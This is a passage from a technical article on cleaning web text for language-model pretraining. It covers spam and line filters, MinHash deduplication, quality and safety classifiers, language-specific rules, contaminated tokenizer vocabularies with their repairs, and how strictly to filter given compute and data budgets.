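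The difference in retention doesn't show whether the additional pages are any good, so Li and colleagues are wrong to take it as proof that the old rules discard too much useful text. Their own classifier removed about a third of the documents that the relaxed rules had kept.

### Advertisements and menus within a page

C4 was already removing individual lines in 2019, such as warnings that a page needs JavaScript. FLUX removes lines that match any of 11 patterns, including cookie notices, "Follow us", like counts, lone dates and lines written mostly in capitals. If this removes more than 5 percent of a page's words, FLUX rejects the whole page.

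This last check removed 0.70 percent of tokens, while the line patterns removed 0.32 percent. It could help against spam, since a page with a lot of junk around it probably has other problems. But none of the patterns matches a gambling slogan, so spam counts towards the 5 percent only if it also looks like a menu or a cookie notice.

JoyAI-LLM Flash uses a model here instead of patterns. Embedded advertisements and navigation bars survived the earlier filters, so its developers fine-tuned a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to judge every line. This step seems the best suited of any in these pipelines to a real article with spam around it, because it can remove the spam and keep the article. However, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* gives no error rates for the filter. The filter would also work poorly when the extractor puts the slogans and the article's first sentence on the same line.

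### Deduplication

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so a pipeline that combines years of crawls has mostly copies. The pipeline can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page's text, and it keeps one page per fingerprint. This step removed 67 percent of Olmo 3's remaining documents and 78 percent of CuraWeb's, where it came right after language filtering.

Near-copies need another method, usually MinHash. It cuts each page into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words, and defines the overlap of two pages as

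```
s = number of sequences on both pages ÷ number of sequences on either page
```

Comparing every pair of pages this way would take far too long. Instead, a hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the pipeline records only the smallest number for each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. The two pages have the same smallest number only if it comes from a sequence they share, so their smallest numbers match with probability s.

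The pipeline repeats the process with many hash functions and arranges the results in b bands of r numbers each. Two pages match if all r numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s^r, so the chance that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, and the chance of a match is

```
P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b
```

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8 numbers, as does its multilingual successor, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2*. For two pages with 75 percent overlap:

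```
0.75^8           = 0.100
(1 − 0.100)^14   = 0.228
P = 1 − 0.228    = 0.772
```

The pipeline therefore matches them about 77 percent of the time. The probability rises steeply around this point:

| Overlap | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

MinHash works well on spam pages that are nearly identical, but it fails to catch the same spam on different articles. Suppose two pages share 200 sequences of spam, and each also has 800 sequences of its own article. Their overlap is 200 ÷ 1,800, or 11 percent, and the chance of a match is less than one in a million. Spam can also keep MinHash from matching copied articles. If two sites copy the same 800 sequences and each adds 200 different sequences of spam, the overlap falls to 67 percent and the chance of a match to 43 percent.

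Olmo 3's deduplication step keeps the most recently crawled page in each group of copies. If someone hacked the site between two crawls, that page may be the one with the spam.

Two pipelines also look for repeated passages, which works better on pasted spam. Olmo 3 marks any passage of at least 500 bytes that occurs more than once and removes all but one or a few of the copies. Five hundred bytes is about 167 Chinese characters, so a long block of slogans would qualify but a single slogan would not. The step removed 14 percent of the text. It ran separately on 57 parts of the dataset, so a block of spam could survive once in each.

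FLUX checks each paragraph for word sequences it has already processed. It records these sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can wrongly show a new sequence as already recorded but never the reverse. If more than 80 percent of a paragraph's sequences are in the table, FLUX deletes the paragraph, and it deletes the whole page if it has deleted enough of the page's paragraphs. These errors become more common when the table is too small for the data. In one of Gowtham and colleagues' tests, the table was 91 percent full and the pipeline deleted 8 gigabytes more than it did with a larger table.

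Li and colleagues found that MinHash misses nearly identical pages generated from a template, such as salary calculators for every US state, because their wording varies just enough. Some groups contain hundreds of thousands of these pages. To find them, CuraWeb represents each page as a list of numbers and compares the lists. This is error-prone because technical pages on the same subject also resemble each other. Even among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, 37.5 percent were not real duplicates.

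CuraWeb therefore assigns 2 to 8 points to each close match and removes a page only when its total exceeds 10, which takes at least two matches. The error rate in the top group fell to 28 percent. The step removed 19 percent of the documents left after MinHash, so the number of wrongly removed pages may still be large.

### Quality classifiers

Rules can't recognise a page that is grammatical but worthless, so pipelines use a quality classifier, a small model that learns to distinguish good examples from ordinary web text. DCLM's good examples were answers to users' instructions and text from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Olmo 3* adds chatbot conversations to these examples. It also sorts the web text into 24 topics, one of which is adult content, and 20 quality levels, which gives the developers 480 groups to choose from.

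Computing time limits the size of the classifier. Gowtham and colleagues' fastText classifier took 30 minutes to process 100 billion tokens, while a BERT model with 110 million parameters took 21.5 hours. FLUX runs two fastText classifiers and keeps a page if either accepts it. One is DCLM's, and the other looks for pages that resemble the practice questions of nine benchmarks. Gowtham and colleagues evaluate FLUX on the same nine benchmarks, so its good results on them are partly due to how it selects pages.

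A classifier that gives a page a single score may miss spam around a good article, because the article makes up most of the text. CuraWeb uses a 300-million-parameter model that gives each page nine scores, and it drops a page if its writing, coherence, completeness or safety score is too low. GPT-4o labelled the 500,000 training examples, which is reasonable for English. A developer who copied the method for Chinese would need another labeller, because GPT-4o misreads many of the Chinese slogans it would have to recognise.

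### A cheap spam detector from two models

KenLM is a program that builds very simple language models by counting short sequences of words, and it needs no graphics processors. Pipelines have long used it to calculate a page's perplexity, which is low when the page resembles the text the model was trained on. A classifier trained only on good text has difficulty catching politely written advertising, so *Rethinking KenLM* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model trained on bad text.

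The "good" model learned from scientific papers and textbook-style text, and the "bad" one from a million tweets and 776,142 spam messages. Kim and colleagues put the two perplexities on a common scale and combine them:

```
z     = (perplexity − average perplexity) ÷ standard deviation
score = 0.7 × z_good − 0.3 × z_bad
```

A low score means a good page. Take a casino advertisement and a textbook page that are equally well written, each with a z_good of −0.5. The advertisement closely resembles spam, so its z_bad is −2, while the textbook page's is +1:

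```
advertisement: 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × (−2) =  0.25
textbook page: 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × 1    = −0.65
```

The combined score distinguishes the two pages, while the good model's score alone does not. In Kim and colleagues' data, using both models removed an advertisement for online roulette that the good model alone had let through. Processing 211 million pages with both models took 65 minutes on a 128-core machine and cost about $2.50, compared with $1.42 for the good model alone.

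Kim and colleagues tested the method by keeping the best-scoring 30 or 60 percent of pages and measuring what share of the educational pages this kept. The average was 89.2 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the good model alone and 84.4 percent for a fastText classifier trained on the same data. This figure, which they call recall, doesn't measure how much spam the method catches. In addition, the pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that other filters had already cleaned.

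Adapting the method to Chinese spam would take little work. A developer could train the bad model on pages that a keyword list had flagged and a person had checked. Real spam would probably work better than offensive text, since adding hate speech to the bad model's training data made Kim and colleagues' results worse.

### Safety classifiers and benchmark removal

Safety classifiers look for pornography, hate speech and other prohibited content. JoyAI-LLM Flash uses a BERT model for this but doesn't report its error rate. For Portuguese, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues had a large Qwen model label 700,000 documents for toxicity and educational value, then trained small classifiers on the labels (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026). *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German-first model, describes a simpler method that measures the proportion of profane words on a page, so that one profane word isn't enough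 to reject it. Any of these methods may catch explicit pornographic spam, but they would probably miss a lottery advertisement.

Pipelines also remove benchmark questions, which aren't spam, because a model's score on a test means little if the model has already read the questions and answers. To find them, pipelines search the training data for passages that match the test word for word. Gowtham and colleagues checked about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and found matches in only 243. This kind of search misses reworded or translated questions. It can also delete harmless pages that share a common phrase with a test question. JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers found that they were losing too much text this way, so they added a list of phrases for the search to ignore.

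### Why English rules leave Chinese and Korean spam in place

Nearly every rule above counts words, which a program finds in English by splitting the text at spaces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the same program would treat a whole sentence as one word. Even if a better program splits the sentence correctly, most of the words are too short for English limits. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which introduced a bilingual model, gives rules specifically for English that require an average word length of 3 to 10 letters and a minimum share of stop words, and almost any Chinese page would fail them. Korean uses spaces, but it attaches grammatical endings to nouns, so the same noun appears in many forms and a simple count underestimates how often it occurs.

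A developer who runs the English rules on Chinese text therefore loses nearly everything, including the good pages. The easy solution is to switch the rules off for Chinese, but then they no longer remove spam, and the other steps don't make up for this. Blocklists cover English sites best, and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* had to extend one because it included only some Japanese sites. FLUX's line patterns are English phrases such as "Read more". FLUX also saves the pages that fail its English filter in a separate multilingual collection, and at that point they have passed only the address filters.

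FineWeb2 adapts the rules to each language. Penedo and colleagues, mostly at Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, cleaned text in more than 1,000 languages from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The main changes are:

- **Words.** The pipeline uses a separate word splitter for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and many other languages, and borrows one from a related language where none exists.
- **Language scores.** Each language has its own minimum score, set at the median minus one standard deviation and kept between 0.3 and 0.9. mC4 required 0.7 for every language.
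- **Stop words.** A word counts as a stop word if it is frequent enough in reference texts such as the language's Wikipedia. A page must contain at least two.
- **Other limits.** The pipeline calculates limits on word length, repetition and so on from statistics for each language.

To choose how to calculate these limits, Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models on text in nine languages. For the repetition rules, the best method set each language's limit the same number of standard deviations from that language's average as in English. Suppose that repeated text makes up 5 percent of an average English page, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An English limit of 20 percent is then three standard deviations above the average. If the Chinese average and standard deviation are both 8, the Chinese limit is 8 + 3 × 8 = 32 percent.

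This makes sense if Chinese pages are naturally more repetitive. But the statistics for these rules come from Common Crawl, which includes spam. If spam is the reason for the higher average, the method makes the rule more lenient where there is more spam to remove. Penedo and colleagues had a related problem with stop words, because some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words ended up on the list.

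Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested, which included Chinese but not Korean. Models trained on datasets that native speakers had cleaned with hand-written rules sometimes did better still. These tests compared benchmark scores and didn't measure how much spam remained, so a developer who uses FineWeb2's Chinese or Korean text should still train a tokenizer on a sample and check its longest tokens for spam.

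## Matching the tokenizer's data to the model's data, and repairing a contaminated vocabulary

Cleaning a model's training text doesn't clean its vocabulary if the developer built the tokenizer from different text. Sander Land, co-author of the method for finding under-trained tokens, told MIT Technology Review that the tokenizer's data should represent the model's data well. A developer who filters pornography and spam out of the model's data should run the same filters on the tokenizer's data.

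The table shows what to expect from each combination.

| | Model's text cleaned | Model's text not cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's text cleaned | No slogan tokens, and the model learns little spam | No slogan tokens, but the model learns spam in ordinary pieces |
| Tokenizer's text not cleaned | Slogan tokens that mean almost nothing to the model | Slogan tokens that the model knows mainly from other spam |

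Matching the tokenizer's data to the model's data prevents most under-trained tokens, but it does not keep out spam. If a developer filters neither dataset, the two match and the vocabulary still fills up with slogans from spam pages.

The tokenizer's training data and the model's don't need the same mix of languages. A developer who gives the tokenizer extra Hindi can still take that text from the filtered pages.

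Timing is the harder problem. As Land explained, developers keep improving the filters for months after they train the tokenizer, so the tokenizer's training text has passed through only the early versions. Training a tokenizer takes much less compute than training a model, so developers could train a new one just before the main run. But they would then have to tokenize the whole dataset again, and results from earlier test models may no longer apply exactly.

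A check that needs less compute is to count how often each token occurs in the final training text. Tokens that hardly ever occur will be under-trained. The developer can still remove them at this stage, and then has to retokenize only the few documents that contain them.

### Building a clean vocabulary

A developer who is starting from scratch can follow these steps:

1. Clean and deduplicate the full dataset. A page with 500 copies adds its phrases to the counts 500 times.
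2. Take the tokenizer's sample from the cleaned dataset, not from the raw crawl.
3. Limit how much any one page or site can add to a count.
4. Train a trial tokenizer and have someone who knows each language read its longest tokens.
5. Find the pages behind the bad entries, remove the spam from them, and drop any bad entries that remain.
6. Retrain the tokenizer and read the longest tokens again.

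The last step is necessary because a vocabulary has a fixed size. If the developer removes 700 slogans, the next 700 candidates take their places, and some of those may also be slogans.

### Counting a phrase once per page

BPE normally counts every occurrence of a pair. In the invented corpus of four pages, "winbig" appeared six times on one page, while "the" and "river" appeared once on each of the other three. The table shows the first six merges, with their counts in brackets, under the normal method and under one that counts each pair once per page.

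| Merge | Every occurrence | Once per page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wi (6) | th (3) |
| 2 | win (6) | the (3) |
| 3 | winb (6) | ri (3) |
| 4 | winbi (6) | riv (3) |
| 5 | winbig (6) | rive (3) |
| 6 | th (3) | river (3) |

With the second method, each pair in "winbig" counts only once. The slogan doesn't become a token until merge 29, after every other word in the corpus.

Real spam covers many pages, so this method may not be enough. Take three phrases in a larger invented dataset:

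| Phrase | Every occurrence | Once per page | Once per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan A: 2,000 pages on 300 sites, 60 times a page | 120,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Slogan B: 20,000 pages on 400 sites, 3 times a page | 60,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| "life cycle": 15,000 pages on 6,000 sites, twice a page | 30,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |

Counting each phrase once per page ranks slogan A below "life cycle" but leaves slogan B above it. Counting once per site ranks both slogans far below it. A slogan planted on 10,000 hacked sites would still rank above it, so the data is cleaned before the phrases are counted.

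These methods also make the tokenizer less efficient. BPE counts every occurrence because joining the most frequent pairs shortens the text the most. If a word counts only once per page, a word that appears 100 times on a page gets no more weight than one that appears once. A limit of three or five occurrences per page would be a reasonable compromise, as would the logarithmic weighting that Chizhov and colleagues tried on code.

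Tokenizer programs usually split text at spaces and punctuation, then store each distinct piece with its count. Limiting those counts works in English, but a Chinese slogan repeated 67 times without spaces or punctuation is one long piece with a count of one, so the limit misses it. The developer has to apply the limit to the pairs inside the piece or remove the repetition first.

### Blocking tokens at output

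Once a model is in use, the quickest repair is to stop it from producing the bad tokens. The software that runs the model sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest:

```
new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − total probability of blocked tokens)
```

This needs no training and almost no computing time. How well it works depends on how likely the correct token is compared with the other tokens that remain. Suppose a tool call needs a marker token, and the model gives the marker 55 percent, a gambling slogan 40 percent and all other tokens 5 percent. Blocking the slogan raises the marker to 92 percent. If the marker starts at only 2 percent and the slogan at 60 percent, blocking the slogan raises the marker to just 5 percent, and the model will almost certainly choose another wrong token. In the faulty tool calls that developers reported in 2026, the stray text also included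 Thai, Armenian and Georgian, so blocking Chinese slogans would probably have fixed only some of the calls.

Blocking also doesn't help when a user types a slogan, because the model still processes it with the same poor embedding. It can interfere with legitimate answers too. "Watch online" is one of GPT-4o's polluted tokens, and if it is blocked, the model has to build the phrase from smaller tokens, which it has rarely done before. Because the model can build a slogan the same way, blocking doesn't guarantee that the slogan never appears.

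### Removing or reassigning entries

Removing a slogan from the tokenizer's vocabulary also helps the model read it, because the tokenizer then splits the slogan into smaller pieces that the model may know better. GPT-4 Turbo, whose tokenizer splits the slogans, repeated every one correctly. But it was trained with those splits from the start, so a model whose tokenizer is changed late might not do as well.

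Anyone who runs gpt-oss can make this change with tiktoken. The instructions in Jain's *tiktoken* (2026) for adding entries to a vocabulary also work for removing them:

```
import tiktoken

base = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_harmony")
bad = {s.encode("utf-8") for s in slogans}
kept = {piece: number
        for piece, number in base._mergeable_ranks.items()
        if piece not in bad}

trimmed = tiktoken.Encoding(
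    name="o200k_harmony_trimmed",
    pat_str=base._pat_str,
    mergeable_ranks=kept,
    special_tokens=base._special_tokens,
)
```

Here `slogans` is the list of entries to remove, which must include the leftover pieces. If the developer removes only "winbig", the tokenizer produces "winbi" and "g", and the model was never trained on "winbi" as a separate token. Removing "winb", "winbi" and "winbig" leaves "win", "b", "i" and "g", which the model was probably trained on. The code changes only the model's input, so the developer also has to block the removed tokens at output.

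The code leaves gaps in the numbering and doesn't touch the model's weights. Deleting the unused rows as well would save very little. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and each embedding has 2,880 numbers. Every token has a row in both the input and the output table, so for GPT-4o's 773 polluted tokens the saving is:

```
773 × 2,880 × 2 = 4.5 million parameters
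```

That is 0.02 percent of the smaller model's 20.9 billion. Renumbering the remaining tokens to close the gaps would also make any text already stored as token numbers unreadable.

Trimming saves more when it removes whole languages. Deedy Das estimated that about 25 percent of GPT-4o's tokens are in languages other than English. Removing 50,000 tokens from the smaller gpt-oss model would save 288 million parameters, or 1.4 percent. The model would need more tokens for the same text in the removed languages, which would make it slower and more expensive to use.

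A developer can also give a slogan's number to something useful, such as a common word. The row then needs training for its new meaning, and any software with the old vocabulary will decode the number incorrectly. For example, if OpenAI gave token 185,946 to a new chat marker, an outdated program would display the token's current text, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Adding entries at the end of the list avoids this decoding error. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which uses GPT-4o's vocabulary plus extra tokens for formatting conversations.

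### Training on the neglected tokens

A developer can instead teach the model what the slogans mean by training it further on passages that use and explain them. A thousand passages of 100 tokens for each of the 773 polluted tokens would total about 77 million tokens. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, so the extra training would take relatively little compute. Writing varied and accurate passages about gambling slogans would probably take more effort than the training.

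The main risk of the extra training is that the model becomes more likely to produce the slogans, though loss masking could prevent this. The training can't help leftover pieces like "winbi".

Only someone who can train the model can make this repair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for the company's flagship model, so customers can't repair it themselves.

### Replacing the tokenizer

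A new tokenizer removes every bad entry at once, but the model's embeddings were trained for the old vocabulary. One shortcut is to copy the embeddings of tokens that appear in both vocabularies and start each new token at the average of its old pieces' embeddings. A new token for "lifecycle" might start halfway between "life" and "cycle". The developer then has to train the model further, because the rest of the network learned from text split by the old tokenizer.

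The alternative is to train a new model from scratch. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so no developer would retrain a model just to remove gambling slogans from its vocabulary. For a developer who is already training a new model, changing the vocabulary adds little to the computing cost.

A new tokenizer can change customers' bills. In July 2026, Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* compared tokenizers on a 2,888-character file of computer code. Anthropic's previous tokenizer split the file into 898 tokens and its newest one into 1,178. At the same price per token, the file costs 31 percent more to process, and a context window of the same size holds 24 percent less of such code. The test used only one file and was run by a company that sells AI coding tools, and the effect differs between kinds of text. A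 new tokenizer can also lower costs. According to Das, GPT-4o's tokenizer cut them by a factor of almost four in some languages.

### OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI has kept GPT-4o's vocabulary, o200k_base, for many later models. The Docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken-rs*, a third-party version of tiktoken, lists it for o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 series, and lists an extended version, o200k_harmony, for gpt-oss. These models therefore have the same polluted tokens, a problem MIT Technology Review warned about in May 2024.

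OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it kept the vocabulary, so any explanation is an inference. Some of the later models may have started from the weights of earlier ones, in which case a new tokenizer would have needed extra training. Some observers took GPT-5's unchanged tokenizer as a sign that it reused earlier weights. Reused weights are a poor explanation for gpt-oss, because OpenAI describes a separate pretraining run for those models and could have changed the vocabulary then.

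Convenience probably explains more. A shared vocabulary lets OpenAI reuse text it has already tokenized, compare models token by token, and more easily train a small model on a larger one's predictions. It also keeps customers' costs predictable. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* warns that models can tokenize the same text differently, so a lower price per token does not always mean a lower total cost.

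OpenAI may also have thought the damage was too small to matter, since most users never type a polluted token. That view became harder to defend in 2026, when slogans began to appear in customers' tool calls.

Whether GPT-6 has the same vocabulary is unconfirmed. Version 0.14.0 of tiktoken, dated August 17, 2026, predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The library's example uses o200k_base and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has a checklist for customers moving from older models, but it does not mention a new tokenizer. A new tokenizer would change customers' token counts, so the omission suggests that OpenAI kept the old vocabulary, as does William Liu's experiment, in which token counts stayed the same from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.

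If GPT-6 Astra does use this vocabulary, the tokenizer's data and the model's data differ in age as well as in spam. The model's knowledge extends to April 30, 2026, but OpenAI built the vocabulary before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the tokenizer's text would be about two years older than the newest text in the model's training data.

A customer can test for the slogans directly with OpenAI's service for counting input tokens. The lottery name 大发快三 is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The customer submits the name and the letter "a" as separate messages for GPT-6 Astra. If the counts match, the name is still a single token in GPT-6 Astra's vocabulary.

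## Deciding how much text to remove

Training on a spam page uses computing time that could have gone to a better page, even if the model never repeats the spam in an answer. But strict filters also remove good text, and a developer who removes too much has to train on the remainder repeatedly. How strict a filter should be depends largely on whether the developer would run out of computing time or text first.

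### Strict filtering on a fixed budget

Two datasets from 2024, FineWeb and DCLM, set the pattern for English. FineWeb uses rules and deduplication, and DCLM adds a quality classifier. Gowtham and colleagues later trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens from each. The DCLM model averaged 50.5 percent on nine benchmarks, and the FineWeb model averaged 48.8 percent. A model trained on the team's own dataset, FLUX, averaged 51.9 percent and matched the DCLM model's final score after only 39 billion tokens, though part of that lead comes from selecting pages that resemble the benchmarks.

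They also measured what each stage of their pipeline added, using a model with 530 million parameters:

| Pipeline up to and including | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 41.2% |
| Rules | 42.4% |
| Deduplication | 45.5% |
| Quality classifiers | 48.2% |

Stricter rules did not always help. A version with the usual page-level rules, including C4's list of bad words, left 23.4 billion tokens after deduplication and scored 44.2 percent. The final version, which dropped that list and removed individual lines instead, left 27.2 billion tokens and scored 45.5 percent.

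The most strictly filtered dataset isn't necessarily the best. Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five datasets. Models trained on their own dataset, CuraWeb, scored 48.1 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for DCLM and 44.3 percent for FineWeb-Edu, the lowest of the five. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, and its three largest topics make up 48 percent of the dataset, compared with 27 percent for CuraWeb's. Removing CuraWeb's model-based filter, which discards about a third of the documents that reach it, hardly changed the scores.

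*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reported that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. The paper suggests that because a classifier measures only a proxy for quality, selecting too hard for that proxy eventually lowers quality itself. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers raise benchmark scores because they remove bad pages, not because the pages they keep are closer to their examples of good text. Both results favour removing the worst text over keeping only the best.

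Gains are smaller on text that other developers have already cleaned. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar pages from FineWeb, the Pile and C4, had Google's Gemini rate samples from each group, and kept the groups with high ratings. Models trained on the result scored 1 to 5 percent higher than models trained on a random sample. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to 52.5 at most. The C4 result is hard to interpret because C4 has 173 billion tokens by the paper's count and each model trained on 172 billion, so the filter must have removed almost nothing.

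Nearly all these experiments fixed the number of training tokens and had more text than they needed, so every junk page took the place of a better one. Strict filtering does best under those conditions.

### Duplicates and memorization

Deduplication makes a model less likely to recite its training text word for word, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). Average scores don't capture this benefit. Spam is an obvious candidate for recitation because spammers paste the same phrases onto thousands of pages.

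However, the number of copies can also be a sign of quality. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), documents with many copies in DCLM-Baseline are likely to be better than average. A model trained on a random sample of that dataset performed better than one trained on a sample taken after full deduplication. But a quality classifier had already filtered DCLM-Baseline. In a raw crawl, a document with many copies could equally be a popular article or a gambling advertisement.

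### Junk at the end of training

The most alarming figures on junk text come from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They further trained four finished models on posts from Twitter, now X. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with different mixtures of the two sets.

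| Share of junk | Reasoning score | Long-text score | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

The models trained on junk often answered without reasoning first. After Xing and colleagues retrained the worst model on 50,000 example instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, it still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the reasoning test.

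With 20 percent junk, though, the model did about as well as with none. When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk as posts that GPT-4o-mini classified as superficial or sensational, even a mixture with 80 percent junk did not harm reasoning. Spam makes up about 2 percent of mC4's Chinese text, so these results give little reason to expect it to cause a general decline. They do suggest filtering most strictly the text used last in training, because no later training will dilute the junk in it.

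### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model trained on a given body of text can get if there is no limit on its size or the number of passes over the data. They compared their unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with what remained after each of the five filters. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens.

For each version, they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for different lengths of time, then measured loss on three sets of English text. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of about 10.8.

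Unfiltered text was the worst choice when little compute was available. The smallest model never did better on it than on the output of the four looser filters, however long it trained. After enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

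Fourteen million tokens may be too few for any large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. A large enough model still did better when trained on the unfiltered text. The rejected text evidently contains something useful, and a model that has already trained on the good pages many times gains more from it than from another pass over them.

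They then deliberately added two kinds of junk: random strings made from 10,000 invented words, and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages even lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the model trained on eight times as many shuffled tokens as normal ones, which was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" near each other, so a model can learn that the two are connected.

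In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training text. They too found that models tolerate moderate corruption, but also that with cleaner data a much smaller model can be sufficient, which reduces the cost of running it.

### Why size helps

Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model in which a network learns several separate patterns, some from good text and some from junk. Each pattern has a strength σ, and the network has room for r of them. Its smallest possible error is:

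```
error = sum of σ² over the patterns that do not fit + unavoidable noise
```

Suppose the junk pattern has strength 3 and two useful patterns have strengths 2 and 1. A network with room for only two patterns learns the junk and the stronger useful pattern. Leaving out the weaker useful pattern adds 1² = 1 to its error. A network with room for three learns all of them, so the junk adds no error.

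The proof assumes that inputs from different patterns are completely distinguishable. Random strings and pages of lottery slogans come close to meeting this assumption, but advertising written to look like a news report does not.

### The projection to 10^30 operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is minute next to the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, this time against the RefinedWeb rules only. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the point at which unfiltered text wins moved quickly:

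| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 billion tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the amount of training needed grew about 150-fold. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text on the smallest sample but never on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data.

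From these results they projected the computing needed for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which is all of Common Crawl before 2023. They made the projection twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both came out near 10^30 arithmetic operations. The usual estimate of a training run's size shows what that would involve:

```
operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens
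```

At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 operations are enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 42 passes through the whole pool. With only four passes, the same number of operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

Filtering still helps anyone who can draw on the whole English web, because the projected threshold is far above the compute used in current training runs. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations, based on xAI's documentation for Grok 4, released in 2025. The threshold is 2,000 times higher. Today's largest runs are probably bigger than Grok 4's, but a forecast they cite expects only 10^29 operations by 2030, a tenth of the threshold. The projection also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, which has far more duplicates.

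The right amount of text to remove may already be different for a developer with little text. The run that needed 100 billion training tokens took about 6 × 10^20 operations, half as many as Gowtham and colleagues used for a single 3-billion-parameter model. If the result holds for other languages, a developer with only 10 billion tokens of raw text could do better without a quality filter.

### Rereading good text instead

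Before loosening a filter, a developer can try training a model on the filtered text more than once. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) tested this on German, which has a lot of web text but much less than English. In the first experiment, every model had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. One model made a single pass over a random sample of FineWeb2's German pages and averaged 34.4 on six benchmarks. Another made 3.6 passes over 28 billion strictly filtered tokens and averaged 39.2.

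This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, because FineWeb2 is already a cleaned dataset and a single pass is far from the point where less strictly filtered text starts to give better results. Strictness alone was not enough, since a rival selection of 21 billion tokens, repeated 4.8 times in training, scored 33.1, below the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the low score to the small models that the selection's developers used to label pages. A model trained on random pages for the first half of training and the strict selection for the second scored 37.6, achieving about two thirds of the full gain.

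Rereading has limits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, trained two 850-million-parameter models on different mixtures. One repeated the best 5 percent of pages about 16 times, the other about 10 times, and the first ended with the worse loss. Their explanation is that each pass over a page teaches less than the one before. In simplified form:

```
share learned after R passes = 1 − e^(−λR)
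```

Here λ depends on the model's size. If a model learns a fifth of what it can from a page in one pass, it learns 59 percent in four passes, 89 percent in ten and 97 percent in sixteen. The last six passes add only 8 percentage points, and the model could easily learn more from new pages of lower quality. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly sets an upper limit on the value of repeated data, however many passes the developer adds.

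Liu and colleagues used their full formula to search for the best mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The resulting mixture drew half its tokens from the top 5 percent of pages and nearly all the rest from the next 15 percent, which meant about 10 passes over the first group and 3 over the second. The best mixture at this scale was still strictly filtered, but it was not limited to the top 5 percent.

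### What average loss leaves out

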